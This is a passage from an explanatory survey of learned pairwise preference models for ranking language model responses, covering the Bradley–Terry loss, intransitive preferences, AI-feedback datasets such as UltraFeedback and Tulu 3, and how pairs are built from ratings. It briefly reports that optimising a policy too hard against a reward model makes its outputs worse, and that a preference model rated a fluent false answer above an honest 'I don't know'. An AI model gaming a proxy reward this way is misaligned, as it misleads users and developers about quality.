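# Learned pairwise preference models for ranking language model responses

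## What a preference model does and the ideas it rests on

A language model that answers the same prompt several times will produce answers of different quality. A preference model is a second model that takes the prompt and these answers, called candidates, and ranks them from best to worst. The model that writes the candidates is called the policy. Developers train the preference model on preference pairs, each of which contains a prompt, a response that a judge chose and one that the judge rejected. The judge can be a person or another language model, and judgements from a language model are called AI feedback.

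A preference pair records which of two responses a judge preferred, but not how good either one is. Both may be excellent, or both may be useless. Researchers' choice to collect data in this form therefore needs explaining.

### Why pairs and not grades

A judge could instead grade each response, say from 1 to 7, but a grade needs a scale, and there isn't one for most of what people want from a written answer. *Paired Comparisons* (Bradley, 1982) recommends pairs for experiments that lack a natural measuring scale. Its motivating example is taste testing, where tasters find subjective judgements easier when they have only a few samples in front of them. *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020) makes a similar point about conversations with chatbots. An evaluator choosing between two conversations only has to look at those two, and doesn't have to hold the same standard from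 the first conversation to the last, as grading requires.

Measurements mostly support this, for machine judges as well as people. *QuRating* (2024) had GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, grade the writing style of documents from 1 to 10 and, separately, pick the better document in every pair. Both results were then compared with the researchers' own judgements using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two orderings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The pairwise choices scored 0.79 and the grades 0.61, though on only 45 pairs. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), human annotators worked faster and agreed with each other more when comparing than when rating.

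*Elo-Evolve* (2026) reports that a model's pairwise judgements were 4.5 times less noisy than its absolute scores, but they were still often wrong. In the same experiments, the model picked the better response only 55.1% of the time when the two were one quality step apart, and 64.4% of the time when they were three steps apart.

Part of the benefit of pairwise comparison seems to come from seeing both responses, regardless of what the judge then has to output. In *MENLO* (2025), a study of response quality in 47 languages, judges with a detailed five-point rubric graded responses better when they saw two together than when they saw one alone, even though they still graded each response separately.

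A choice between two responses doesn't record how much better the winner was. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, let crowdworkers mark the strength of each preference, then dropped the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally. Some of the lost information can be recovered from how often judges pick one response over the other. If judges nearly always pick A over B but split evenly on B and C, the gap between A and B is probably larger. The Bradley–Terry model formalizes this idea.

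### The Bradley–Terry model and its loss

Suppose every response has a hidden number r, its score. The model makes the probability that a judge prefers A to B depend on the difference between the two scores and on nothing else:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

If response A scores 1.2 and response B scores 0.2, the difference is 1, and the predicted probability that the judge picks A is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of 3 for A gives about 0.95.

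Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 also give 0.73, because the formula uses only the difference between them. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and developers set it by convention. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) shifted all scores so that a set of human-written answers averaged zero. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the training data contain no comparisons between prompts, and a response that scores 2 on one prompt is not necessarily better than a response that scores 1 on another.

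An older way to write the formula gives each item a positive "worth" w, equal to exp(r), so that P = wA / (wA + wB). Bradley works through a taste test of four versions of a product, with 372 comparisons. The fitted worths are 0.11, 0.52, 0.23 and 0.14. They give a probability of 0.83 that a taster chooses version 2 over version 1, and tasters did so in 112 of 140 comparisons, or 0.80. No taster compared versions 3 and 4, but their worths give a probability of 0.62 that a taster would choose version 3, so the items can be ranked without comparing every pair.

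Bradley's method fits one number per product, so it has no answer for a fifth product. For language models, developers replace the list of numbers with a neural network that computes the score from the text of the prompt and the response. The network can then score responses that no judge has ever seen. To train it, they minimise a loss, a number that is large when the network orders a pair wrongly:

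loss = −log P(chosen preferred to rejected)

| Score of chosen minus score of rejected | P(chosen preferred) | Loss | Pull on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| +5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| +1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| −5 | 0.007 | 5.01 | 0.993 |

If the chosen response scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.2, the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the loss is 1.31. The last column is the slope of the loss, which determines how strongly a training step pushes the two scores apart. It equals one minus the probability, so pairs that the network already orders correctly by a wide margin hardly affect it, and it learns mostly from the pairs it orders wrongly.

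Training can't distinguish a wrong label from a mistake by the model. If an annotator clicks the wrong button on an easy pair, the model will strongly disagree with the label, so the pair will have nearly the largest effect on training that a single pair can have. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, allowed for this by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, because people sometimes slip even when one option is much better.

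Bai and colleagues tested whether real choices follow the curve by plotting how often crowdworkers had picked the higher-scored response against the difference in scores. The match was very close for a model trained only on comparisons of helpfulness. For a model trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, people picked the higher-scored response slightly more often than the formula predicted.

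A preference model can also use a curve other than the logistic one. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) collect more than a dozen derivations of the Bradley-Terry model in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, and note that its main rival, which uses the normal distribution, usually gives very similar results.

### Three kinds of preference model

The formula needs a score for each response, but a model can also compare responses without one. A scalar reward model reads one response at a time and gives it a number, and uses pairs only in training. *PaTaRM* (2025) describes the usual construction, a language model with an added output layer that produces a single value. A pairwise comparator, of which PairRanker is an early example, reads two responses together and outputs which is better. This restores the advantage of seeing both responses, but *RewardAnything* (2025) notes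 that the work of comparing all pairs grows with the square of the number of candidates. Sixteen candidates need 16 readings from a scalar model and 120 from a comparator. A generative reward model is a language model trained to write out its judgement, often with reasoning, before giving a score or a choice. It may read one response or two. The model in *IRPM* (2026) reads one and writes a critique and then a score, but still learns from preference pairs.

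Writing out a judgement does not always make it better. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 100 models on picking the right answer, mostly from four options. A scalar model with 8 billion parameters came first with 84.1%, while Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as a judge, reached 79.5%.

### What a single score cannot express

Scalar models have a limit that no amount of training removes. Suppose a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Preferences like these are intransitive, and they need not come from carelessness. Imagine a judge who picks whichever response wins on two of three criteria:

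- accuracy, where the order is A, B, C
- clarity, where it is B, C, A
- brevity, where it is C, A, B

Preferring the response that wins on more criteria is a sensible rule, but it can produce a cycle in which A beats B on accuracy and brevity, B beats C on accuracy and clarity, and C beats A on clarity and brevity.

Three scores, one per response, cannot reproduce a cycle in which A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. If rA is greater than rB and rB is greater than rC, then rA is greater than rC, so the model has to rank A above C. A bigger network doesn't help, because it still gives each response a single number.

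The Bradley–Terry model requires more than the absence of cycles. It sets the log odds that A beats B equal to rA − rB, so the log odds around the loop sum to zero: (rA − rB) + (rB − rC) + (rC − rA) = 0. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) states that scores can reproduce the preferences if and only if this holds for every cycle.

Suppose each response in the loop beats the next 70% of the time. Each log odds is then 0.85, and the sum is 2.54. The model fits best by giving all three responses the same score, so it predicts 50% for every pair and misses a strong pattern in the data. The test can also fail when there is no cycle. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, the formula requires A to beat C 84% of the time. If judges pick A over C only 70% of the time, scores can still get the order right, but they can't match all three probabilities.

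With messier data, the ranking itself can be wrong. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* derives cases in which the fitted scores reverse the ranking that judges would give on careful reflection. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) warns that fitting plain scores to data with cycles can distort the ranking.

A pairwise comparator avoids the restriction because it computes its verdict from both responses at once. Such a design has to meet only one condition, which is that swapping the two responses flips the sign of the result (*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, 2026). In *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024), researchers trained a model of this type and a Bradley–Terry model on deliberately cyclic preferences, and the pairwise model captured cycles that the Bradley–Terry scores could not. This shows that a comparator can represent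 cycles, but not how often they occur in ordinary judgements. Bradley found in food and consumer tests that the Bradley–Terry model usually fits well, and that when it fails, one product often has a characteristic that the others lack. Even with a pairwise comparator, anyone who wants a ranking has to break the cycles.

A single score also hides disagreement between judges. In a small example that Bradley takes from the 1952 paper, two tasters compared pork roasts from pigs on three diets. One taster chose the first diet in 1 of 10 comparisons, and the other chose it in 7 of 10. The pooled data show no clear difference between the diets, although the tasters plainly had opposite tastes. A preference model trained on pooled labels fits the same kind of average.

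### What developers do with the verdicts

Best-of-N, the simplest use of a preference model, samples N responses to a prompt and keeps the one the model ranks first. Bai and colleagues usually set N to 16 when they used best-of-N to gather data.

In reinforcement learning, the policy writes a response, the preference model's score serves as the reward, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward when the policy drifts far from its starting point, because the drift makes the preference model's scores unreliable.

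*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), or DPO, trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate preference model. It scores each response by the log of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under a fixed reference model, times a constant, and uses these scores in the Bradley–Terry loss. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that this works because the true reward differs from the score only by a term that depends only on the prompt, which cancels when the loss compares two responses to the same prompt.

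### From taste tests to assistants

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the formula in the late 1920s as a way to rate chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. For decades it was used mainly in statistics and psychology. Christiano and colleagues applied it to modern reinforcement learning in 2017. They showed people pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games, asked which was better, and fitted a reward to the answers. About an hour of human time was enough to train a simulated robot to do a backflip.

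*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to text. The OpenAI team collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, trained a scalar reward model on comparisons of this kind, and used its score as the reward. People preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times its size that had only learned to imitate human summaries. The team also found that optimising hard enough against the reward model eventually made the summaries worse, which is the method's characteristic failure. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* explains that the reward model is only a proxy for human preferences.

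Ouyang and colleagues built InstructGPT, which extended the method from summaries to instructions in general. To gather comparisons faster, they had labellers rank between four and nine responses at once, with nine responses yielding 36 pairs. The labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. When the team shuffled the pairs together as if they were independent, the reward model overfit in a single pass, so they processed all the pairs from one prompt together. Labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, and OpenAI announced in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) that the InstructGPT models had become the default on its developer platform.

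A few months later, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic described an assistant built along similar lines, with preference models of up to 52 billion parameters and, in the later stages, new human comparisons about every week. They found that a preference model trained mainly on helpfulness did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and vice versa, while a model trained on a mixture of the two kinds of data learned both. The preference models could also make serious mistakes, in the worst case scoring a fluent but subtly false account of American presidential elections far above an honest "I don't know".

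The loss has stayed in use longer than these systems. In 2025, Malik and colleagues still called training on chosen and rejected pairs with the Bradley–Terry formula the canonical approach, though they acknowledged reports that simpler DPO-type methods often work better for training the policy.

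## Collecting responses from several models and having an AI judge rate them

The comparisons behind InstructGPT and Anthropic's early assistant came from paid annotators, which is expensive. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis*, cite an estimate of about $0.67 per human preference label and put the cost of a machine score that relies on OpenAI's GPT-4o at about $0.005. At those prices, 64,000 human labels would cost about $43,000 and 64,000 machine scores about $320. The lower price covers only a reference answer, which a program then compares with the responses. A judge that rates several responses and explains each rating costs more because it writes more text. Even so, the gap is wide enough to explain why open dataset builders have moved to AI feedback.

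Researchers choose prompts and a pool of models, have some of those models answer each prompt, and have an AI judge rate the answers. Each choice affects what a preference model can learn. For example, if the model that gives the best answers is also the only one that uses bullet points, the preference model may learn to reward bullet points.

### UltraFeedback's prompts and models

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) described a method that several later projects adapted. The researchers took 63,967 prompts from six public datasets. They used every training question in TruthfulQA and FalseQA, which test truthfulness, and 20,000 prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT. They took another 10,000 each from UltraChat and Evol-Instruct. The rest came from FLAN, a large collection of language tasks, mostly at ten prompts per task. The researchers also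 removed 48 prompts that overlapped with the tests they planned to use later.

The pool had 17 models. Three were commercial (GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and Google's Bard), ten were open models from the LLaMA family, and four were open models from other families, such as Falcon-40B-Instruct. The researchers chose four models at random for each prompt, collecting 255,864 responses in total.

Several models appear in more than one size, such as LLaMA2-Chat with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, to help keep a preference model from confusing style with quality. Models in one family tend to share habits of style. In an example from Cui and colleagues, LLaMA2-70B-Chat begins its answer to a question about vitamin D with "Hello! I'm happy to help you with your question." If this were the only LLaMA2-Chat model in the pool and the judge usually rated its answers highly, the greeting would predict a high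 rating, and a preference model could learn to reward greetings. If the 7-billion-parameter version has the same habit, greetings also appear on weaker answers and no longer indicate quality.

Cui and colleagues offered this as a design argument, without an experiment to isolate it. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, have since worked out how bad the problem gets when the same two models write every pair and the larger model's response always counts as the better one. Suppose the larger model uses bullet points in a share p₁ of its responses and the smaller one in a share p₂. Someone who knew only which responses had bullet points, and who flipped a coin when both or neither did, could guess the label correctly with probability

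1/2 + 1/2 × |p₁ − p₂|

Suppose every pair compares the same two models, and the preferred response always comes from the model that uses bullet points in 80% of its responses, while the other uses them in 30%. Someone who picks the response with bullet points, and guesses when both or neither have them, is right 75% of the time without reading either response. Collecting more pairs from these two models doesn't help, because the same difference in formatting is present throughout. When the models change from pair to pair, the one that uses more bullet points sometimes wins and sometimes loses, so the differences tend to cancel.

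Collecting responses from several models doesn't always completely cancel the effects of their stylistic differences. If stronger models generally write longer answers, length will predict the label however many models are in the pool. Models also have to be mixed within each type of prompt. Two models might use a formatting mark equally often overall, but one might use it mostly in mathematics and the other mostly in conversation, and a preference model can learn both patterns during training.

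The experiments fit the theory. Curci and colleagues used DPO to train a small open model, OLMo2-1B-SFT, on responses to one set of prompts. Its average benchmark score rose by 4.80 points when the responses came from many models, but fell by an average of 0.14 points across several runs that each used a single pair of models. Differences in labelling may explain some of this gap, because a judge ranked the many-model data, while the single-pair data was labelled by model size alone. But using responses from more models, still without a judge, recovered part of the loss for most of the models tested, which suggests that variety itself helps.

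Cui and colleagues also varied the responses by giving the model a short principle, drawn at random from a list, before each one. For honesty, the model might be told to use words such as "I guess" and "perhaps" when it is unsure, or to end its answer with a confidence percentage. The researchers wrote an example principle for each aspect of quality and had GPT-4 write more. As a result, even responses from the same model differ in ways that a judge can notice.

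### How GPT-4 rated the responses

GPT-4 rated every response from 1 to 5 separately for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, producing just over a million ratings. Cui and colleagues expected the ratings to be subjective and somewhat random, so they used four techniques to make them more consistent.

GPT-4 rated each aspect separately, because a single overall rating leaves the judge to decide how much a factual error should count against a clear explanation. It also had a written standard for every rating. For instruction-following, 1 means the response is irrelevant, 3 can mean it meets the goal of the task but ignores the restrictions (or the reverse), and 5 means it meets every requirement.

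All four responses to a prompt went into the same request, so that GPT-4 would score them by the same standard. This gives ratings some of the advantage of comparisons, as in the *MENLO* study. GPT-4 also had to write a rationale for each score.

A rationale can improve a score only if the judge writes it first. Cui and colleagues describe asking for the critique before the score, as a form of step-by-step reasoning. The template in *Tulu 3* (2024), which adapted their pipeline, puts each rating before its rationale, although for some aspects the judge first classifies the response and explains the classification.

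In the vitamin D example, the user asks for the general consensus on the best time to take supplements. On instruction-following, GPT-4 gave 3 to a two-sentence answer from Falcon-40B-Instruct, 4 to its own answer, and 5 to the answers from LLaMA2-70B-Chat and UltraLM-13B. It didn't favour its own answer here, but it criticised both lower-rated answers for lacking detail, which the user hadn't asked for. The two top-rated answers were also the longest. One example can't establish a bias towards length, but this one shows how such a bias could affect ratings even when the judge has a written standard.

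Cui and colleagues list other limits. Every conversation in the dataset has a single turn, and they deliberately added no conversations about safety. The method also assumes that GPT-4 can substitute for a human annotator. In their check, GPT-4 agreed with individual annotators about as often as the annotators agreed with one another.

### Four ratings or one

Rating four aspects takes more work than giving one overall score, so it should produce better preference models. Cui and colleagues could test this because they had also collected overall scores. In a separate request for each response, GPT-4, acting as a tutor, wrote advice on improving the answer and then scored it from 1 to 10. The researchers trained scalar reward models on the two kinds of score, starting from the same 13-billion-parameter model, and measured pairwise accuracy on four datasets of human preferences.

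| Training data | Anthropic Helpful | OpenAI WebGPT | OpenAI Summarization | Stanford SHP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the four aspect ratings, plus human preference data | 71.0 | 65.2 | 74.0 | 73.7 |
| Overall score, plus human preference data | 71.0 | 62.0 | 73.0 | 73.6 |
| Average of the four aspect ratings only | 66.7 | 65.1 | 66.8 | 68.4 |

The WebGPT column, which covers answers written with the help of web search, is the most informative because none of the three models had trained on that dataset. The human preference data came from the other three datasets, so the first two models had already trained on similar human labels there, and the quality of the AI feedback made little difference. On WebGPT, the models trained on aspect ratings scored 65.2% with the human data and 65.1% without it, while the model trained on the overall score reached 62.0%. WebGPT has nearly 20,000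 pairs, so the choice of test pairs is unlikely to explain a gap of three points.

The cause of the gap is less clear. Cui and colleagues suggest that rating separate aspects may be more precise, or that GPT-4 may have been more consistent because it saw all four responses at once. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the overall scores came from requests that showed one response at a time. Those requests also used a different scale and had no written standard for each score. The result supports the rating procedure as a whole, but it doesn't show that splitting quality into aspects caused the gap.

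### MixInstruct and labels from text similarity

*LLM-Blender* (Jiang, Ren and Lin, 2023) introduced a dataset called MixInstruct to train and test PairRanker, a comparator for choosing among several models' answers at the time of use. All 11 open models in the pool answered all 110,000 prompts, which produced 1.21 million responses. Choosing among the answers to each prompt made sense because no model was best everywhere. Vicuna came first most often, but on only 21% of the test prompts.

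Each prompt had 11 responses, which form 55 pairs. Jiang and colleagues had ChatGPT compare every pair, with ties allowed, for each of the 5,000 test prompts. They used these 275,000 comparisons to produce a ranking to test against. Doing the same for the 100,000 training prompts would have taken 5.5 million comparisons.

Training used cheaper labels, based on automatic measures such as BARTScore. These measures estimated how similar each response was to the prompt's reference answer, and the more similar response counted as the better one.

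Similarity is a crude measure of quality, since a good answer that takes another approach scores badly. Among the measures that Jiang and colleagues tried, BARTScore agreed best with ChatGPT's rankings, but the correlation was only 0.38. The labels were still informative. The responses with the highest BARTScore had an average ChatGPT rank of 3.69, compared with 6.14 for random picks and 3.90 for the best single model.

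ChatGPT wrote about 72% of the reference answers, GPT-4 wrote another 21%, and people wrote the remaining 7% or so. A preference model trained on these labels therefore learns, to a large extent, to prefer text that resembles the output of OpenAI's models. ChatGPT also judged the responses to the test prompts, with the reference answer in view, so the test was unlikely to expose this bias.

### Larger pools and fewer judgements

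Later datasets mostly kept UltraFeedback's approach, with a language model as judge. Researchers at UC Berkeley built Nectar, which has 183,000 prompts with seven responses each, according to The Decoder's *Starling-7B is a compact but capable LLM trained with AI feedback*. Seven responses form 21 pairs, so Nectar has 3.8 million comparisons in all. The Tulu 3 team updated UltraFeedback's pool of models and its judge to train open models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) has the largest pool of the five but sends the judge only two responses per prompt.

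| Dataset | Models in the pool | Responses written per prompt | Responses judged per prompt | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 17 | 4 | 4 | GPT-4 |
| MixInstruct | 11 | 11 | 11, on test prompts only | ChatGPT |
| Nectar | at least 5 | 7 | 7 | GPT-4 |
| Tulu 3 | 22, plus the model in training | 4 | 4 | GPT-4o |
| ActiveUltraFeedback | 30 | 30 | 2 | a large language model |

The pools have shifted towards models whose weights anyone can download. Nectar's pool included GPT-4 and two versions of GPT-3.5. In Tulu 3's pool, GPT-4o is the only outside model without open weights, and ActiveUltraFeedback uses 30 open models from 12 families. Pools still include several sizes from one family. Tulu 3's has four sizes of Qwen2.5 and three of InternLM2.5.

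*Tulu 3* found that adding new prompts improved results, but forming more pairs from the same responses did not. It took UltraFeedback's 64,000 prompts, each with four responses, and formed up to 383,000 pairs from them. Models trained on the largest set did about as well as models trained on 64,000 pairs, and slightly worse on some tests. Prompts that the model had not seen in earlier training worked slightly better than reused ones, although the best mixture contained both.

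### The trained model's own responses

A preference model usually ranks the responses of one policy. If it was trained only on other models' responses, its training data may not include the mistakes that this policy tends to make. Responses from the policy itself are called on-policy data, and responses from other models are called off-policy data.

UltraFeedback contained a little on-policy data, because UltraLM-13B was one of the 17 models in the pool and Cui and colleagues later trained it with the resulting preference model. The Tulu 3 team included such data on purpose. For one group of prompts, one response always came from the model they were about to train and the other from the outside pool. This produced 19,444 on-policy pairs, compared with 96,911 pairs written entirely by outside models.

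In the team's tests, training on a mix of on-policy and off-policy data gave better results than training on off-policy data alone. These tests used DPO, so they are only indirect evidence about separate preference models.

The pool also needs stronger models as the policy gets stronger. Tulu 3's best mixture beat UltraFeedback by 1.8 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and by 3.3 points for the 70-billion-parameter one. The team suspected that the larger model had less to learn from UltraFeedback because most of the responses in it came from weaker models.

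### Choosing the judge

The choice of judge seems to make little difference. *Tulu 3* had five models rate the same UltraFeedback responses to 10,000 prompts, trained a policy with DPO on each set of ratings, and averaged each policy's scores over a range of benchmarks. The averages fell within 0.7 points of each other: 57.3 with GPT-4o as the judge, 57.2 with the open model Llama 3.1 405B, 57.0 with GPT-4 Turbo, 56.9 with GPT-4o mini and 56.6 with Llama 3.1 70B. *Tulu 3* used GPT-4o largely because it was convenient, cheap per request and fast for large numbers of requests.

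An open judge can also avoid a legal problem, because several providers' terms of use forbid developers from using their models' output to train competing models. GPT-4o and the best open judge differed by only 0.1 points in this test, so a company that plans to sell its model loses very little by using an open judge.

Using a newer judge and newer models to write the responses doesn't guarantee better data. When the Tulu 3 team took prompts from existing datasets and generated new responses and ratings with its own pipeline, the new versions worked better than the originals. But a year later, *Olmo 3* (2025) reported that replacing GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 as the judge and updating the pool of response models produced models that were no better than those trained on the older OLMo 2 preference data, and sometimes worse.

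A plausible reason is that recent models all write fairly good answers, so a pool of only recent models gives the judge answers that differ little in quality. The remedy described in *Olmo 3* fits this explanation, since its developers also paired a strong model with a much weaker one to guarantee a difference. If the explanation is right, a pool should keep some weak models even when better ones are available.

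### Judging only the most useful responses

UltraFeedback's judge rated all four responses to every prompt, including many whose order was obvious. Melikidze and colleagues try to predict which two responses are worth judging. All 30 models answer each prompt, and a reward model predicts a score for every response and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. It does this with a group of small networks that share one language model. The more their scores differ, the less certain the prediction. After each batch of judgements, the reward model trains on all the pairs so far and makes better predictions for the next batch.

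One selection rule, DeltaUCB, picks the two responses whose scores could plausibly be furthest apart. Suppose the reward model predicts a score of 1.0 ± 0.2 for response A, 0.5 ± 1.0 for B, and −1.0 ± 0.3 for C. The predicted scores of A and C are furthest apart, but the largest plausible gap between them is 2.5. B could score as high as 1.5 and C as low as −1.3, a gap of 2.8. DeltaUCB therefore sends B and C to the judge, which gives the reward model training data on B, the response with the most uncertain score.

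Datasets built with this rule or a related one matched or beat those from simpler selection methods while using as little as one-sixth as much judged data. The method reduces only the amount of judging, since it needs 30 responses to each prompt, compared with four for UltraFeedback. It makes most sense when judgements are expensive, such as in specialist fields that require human experts as judges.

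It isn't settled whether wide gaps in quality between responses make better training data. Lee and colleagues divided UltraFeedback's prompts into three groups and trained models on each. The prompts whose four responses differed most in quality generally gave poor results, and the best group was usually the one whose responses were all good and similar in quality. With SimPO, a method related to DPO, a model trained on that third alone won 25.2% of its comparisons on AlpacaEval, a benchmark with an automatic judge, compared with 17.5% for a model trained on the full dataset. With DPO, the full dataset did slightly better, at 18.2% to 17.7%.

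The two studies differ on whether a model learns much from an easy comparison. They don't directly contradict each other, because Lee and colleagues chose among prompts, whereas Melikidze and colleagues chose among responses to the same prompt.

### Deciding the label before writing the response

Preference pairs can also be labeled without a judge. In *RMBoost*, Shen, Xu and colleagues (2024) have a language model write one response, decide whether the second should be better or worse, and then ask the model to rewrite the first that way, listing the aspects to change. In one example, the model makes a summary worse in coverage and accuracy. The label is correct as long as the model follows the request, and a model often finds such a rewrite easier than comparing two finished responses on several aspects.

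A deliberately damaged response may not resemble anything a model would write on its own, so the preference model may train on pairs unlike those it will later rank. Shen and colleagues argue that more reliable labels are worth this mismatch when it is small, because wrong labels distort training badly. In their experiments on three datasets, preference models trained on pairs with damaged responses were more accurate than those trained on other kinds of synthetic pairs, including pairs labelled by a judge.

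The Tulu 3 team used a similar method for prompts with explicit constraints, such as a required format. GPT-4o rewrote each prompt to relax one of its constraints, and the answer to the relaxed prompt became the rejected response to the original. These pairs needed no judge because the rejected response broke a known rule. Training on the resulting set of almost 20,000 pairs clearly improved the model's ability to follow precise instructions. The method only works when a rule stated in the prompt can determine which response is better, so developers still need a judge for most open-ended requests.

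## Turning ratings into training pairs and removing bad ones

The Bradley–Terry loss needs pairs, so a builder who has a list of ratings must decide which responses to pair. Suppose four responses to one prompt have average ratings of 4.50 (A), 3.75 (B), 3.75 (C) and 2.25 (D). They form six pairs. B and C tie, so their pair has no label and the builder drops it. Three common rules differ in which of the remaining five pairs they keep.

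| Pair | Gap | Best against worst | Best against random | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.75 | no | 1 chance in 3 | yes |
| A over C | 0.75 | no | 1 chance in 3 | yes |
| A over D | 2.25 | yes | 1 chance in 3 | yes |
| B and C | 0 | no | no | no |
| B over D | 1.50 | no | no | yes |
| C over D | 1.50 | no | no | yes |

Keeping all pairs gives more training data, but the five pairs reuse the same four responses, and D loses in three of them. This kind of repetition made InstructGPT's reward model overfit, and the Tulu 3 team gained nothing from extra pairs like these. The other two rules lose the information that B and C are better than D. Under "best against random", B and C can only appear as rejected responses, and under "best against worst", they don't appear at all.

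A builder can also train on the whole ranking at once. The Plackett–Luce model, an extension of Bradley–Terry, treats a ranking as a series of choices: the best of all the responses, then the best of those left, and so on. Haldar, Xing and Song (2026) compared this method with ordinary DPO on pairs in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, using the same number of training steps. They measured how well each policy's own probabilities reproduced the target ranking, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Training on the full ranking gave a small gain, from 0.100 to 0.113 for a 0.5-billion-parameter model and from 0.448 to 0.453 for a 7-billion-parameter one.

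### What best-of-N pairs teach

Many builders sample N responses from one model and pair the best response with either the worst or a random one. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) worked out what scores a Bradley–Terry model learns from such pairs, assuming the judge never makes a mistake.

The mathematics is simplest when the rejected response is a fresh sample, independent of the N candidates. With unlimited data, the model then gives each response the score

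score = log(probability of winning best-of-N / probability of being sampled) + constant

Let F be the share of the model's responses that are no better than this one, so that F is 0.9 for a response at the 90th percentile. If no single response is common, the formula reduces to

score = (N − 1) × log F + constant

If the rejected response is instead the worst of N other samples, the score becomes

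score = (N − 1) × log(F / (1 − F)) + constant

Both scores rise with F, so both put the responses in the right order. But the two scores space the responses differently, as these gaps for N = 4 show.

| Comparison | Gap when rejecting a random response | Gap when rejecting the worst |
|---|---|---|
| 50th percentile over 10th | 4.8 | 6.6 |
| 90th percentile over 50th | 1.8 | 6.6 |

Choosing rejected responses at random teaches the model to separate poor answers from middling ones much more sharply than middling ones from good ones. This is a drawback for anyone who mainly wants to rank strong candidates, because a training error can more easily reverse the order of two answers whose scores are close.

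In real datasets, both responses come from the same N candidates, and the chosen one always wins. The model can then keep lowering its loss by pushing the two scores further apart, so no finite scores minimize it. Pukdee and colleagues prove that if the scores are bounded, the learned gaps converge to those of the simpler case as N grows. They converge much faster when the best response is paired with the worst.

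### Choosing N

A larger N widens every gap. When the rejected response is random, the gap between the 90th and 50th percentiles is 0.6 at N = 2, 1.8 at N = 4 and 8.8 at N = 16. Wider gaps make the order easier to learn from few pairs.

The drawback of pairing only the best response with the worst is that the pairs cover less of the range. With two responses, the best is on average at the 67th percentile and the worst at the 33rd, while with 16 they are at the 94th and the 6th. The training data from 16 responses therefore mostly compares excellent answers with terrible ones, and rarely compares two middling answers.

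This matters because Bradley–Terry scores depend on chains of comparisons, like those that ranked versions 3 and 4 in Bradley's taste test. If few comparisons link the middling responses, very different sets of scores fit the training pairs almost equally well, and the data can't determine which set is right. Pukdee and colleagues use a quantity called connectivity to measure how well the comparisons link the responses. In their analysis, the gaps grow in proportion to N, while the bounds on connectivity contain a term that shrinks exponentially.

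A simulation showed the expected trade-off. Large N gave better accuracy with few pairs, but from 8,192 pairs upwards N = 2 did at least as well, and with 131,072 pairs it beat N = 8 by up to 10%. With real responses to UltraFeedback prompts, small N caught up with large N but never beat it, and 2,048 pairs made with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs made with N = 2. "Best against worst" beat "best against random" with few pairs, and the two did about equally well with many.

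Pukdee and colleagues therefore recommend a large N when labels are scarce and a small N when they are cheap. But a large N saves labelling only if the judge can pick the best of many responses at a glance, as a person might with images. If the judge compares two responses at a time, a knockout tournament among 16 takes 15 comparisons. The paper gives the number as about log₂ N, which would be 4, but that is the number of rounds. At 15 comparisons each, the 2,048 pairs required 30,720 comparisons, nearly four times as many as the 8,192 pairs they matched, and twice as many generated responses.

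The builder can also change which responses go into the draw. The gap between two responses grows with the share of samples whose quality falls between theirs, so it helps to have many samples in the quality range where the model must learn to tell responses apart. For a safety dataset, Pukdee and colleagues got their clearest improvement by sampling more low-scoring responses, and lost accuracy by sampling more high-scoring ones. This is another reason to keep some weak models in the pool.

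### Delta learning

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, created pairs without any judge checking which response was better. They used one model's response as the chosen one and a smaller model's, from the same family, as the rejected one. Their hypothesis is that a model can learn from the difference between two responses even when both are worse than what it already writes.

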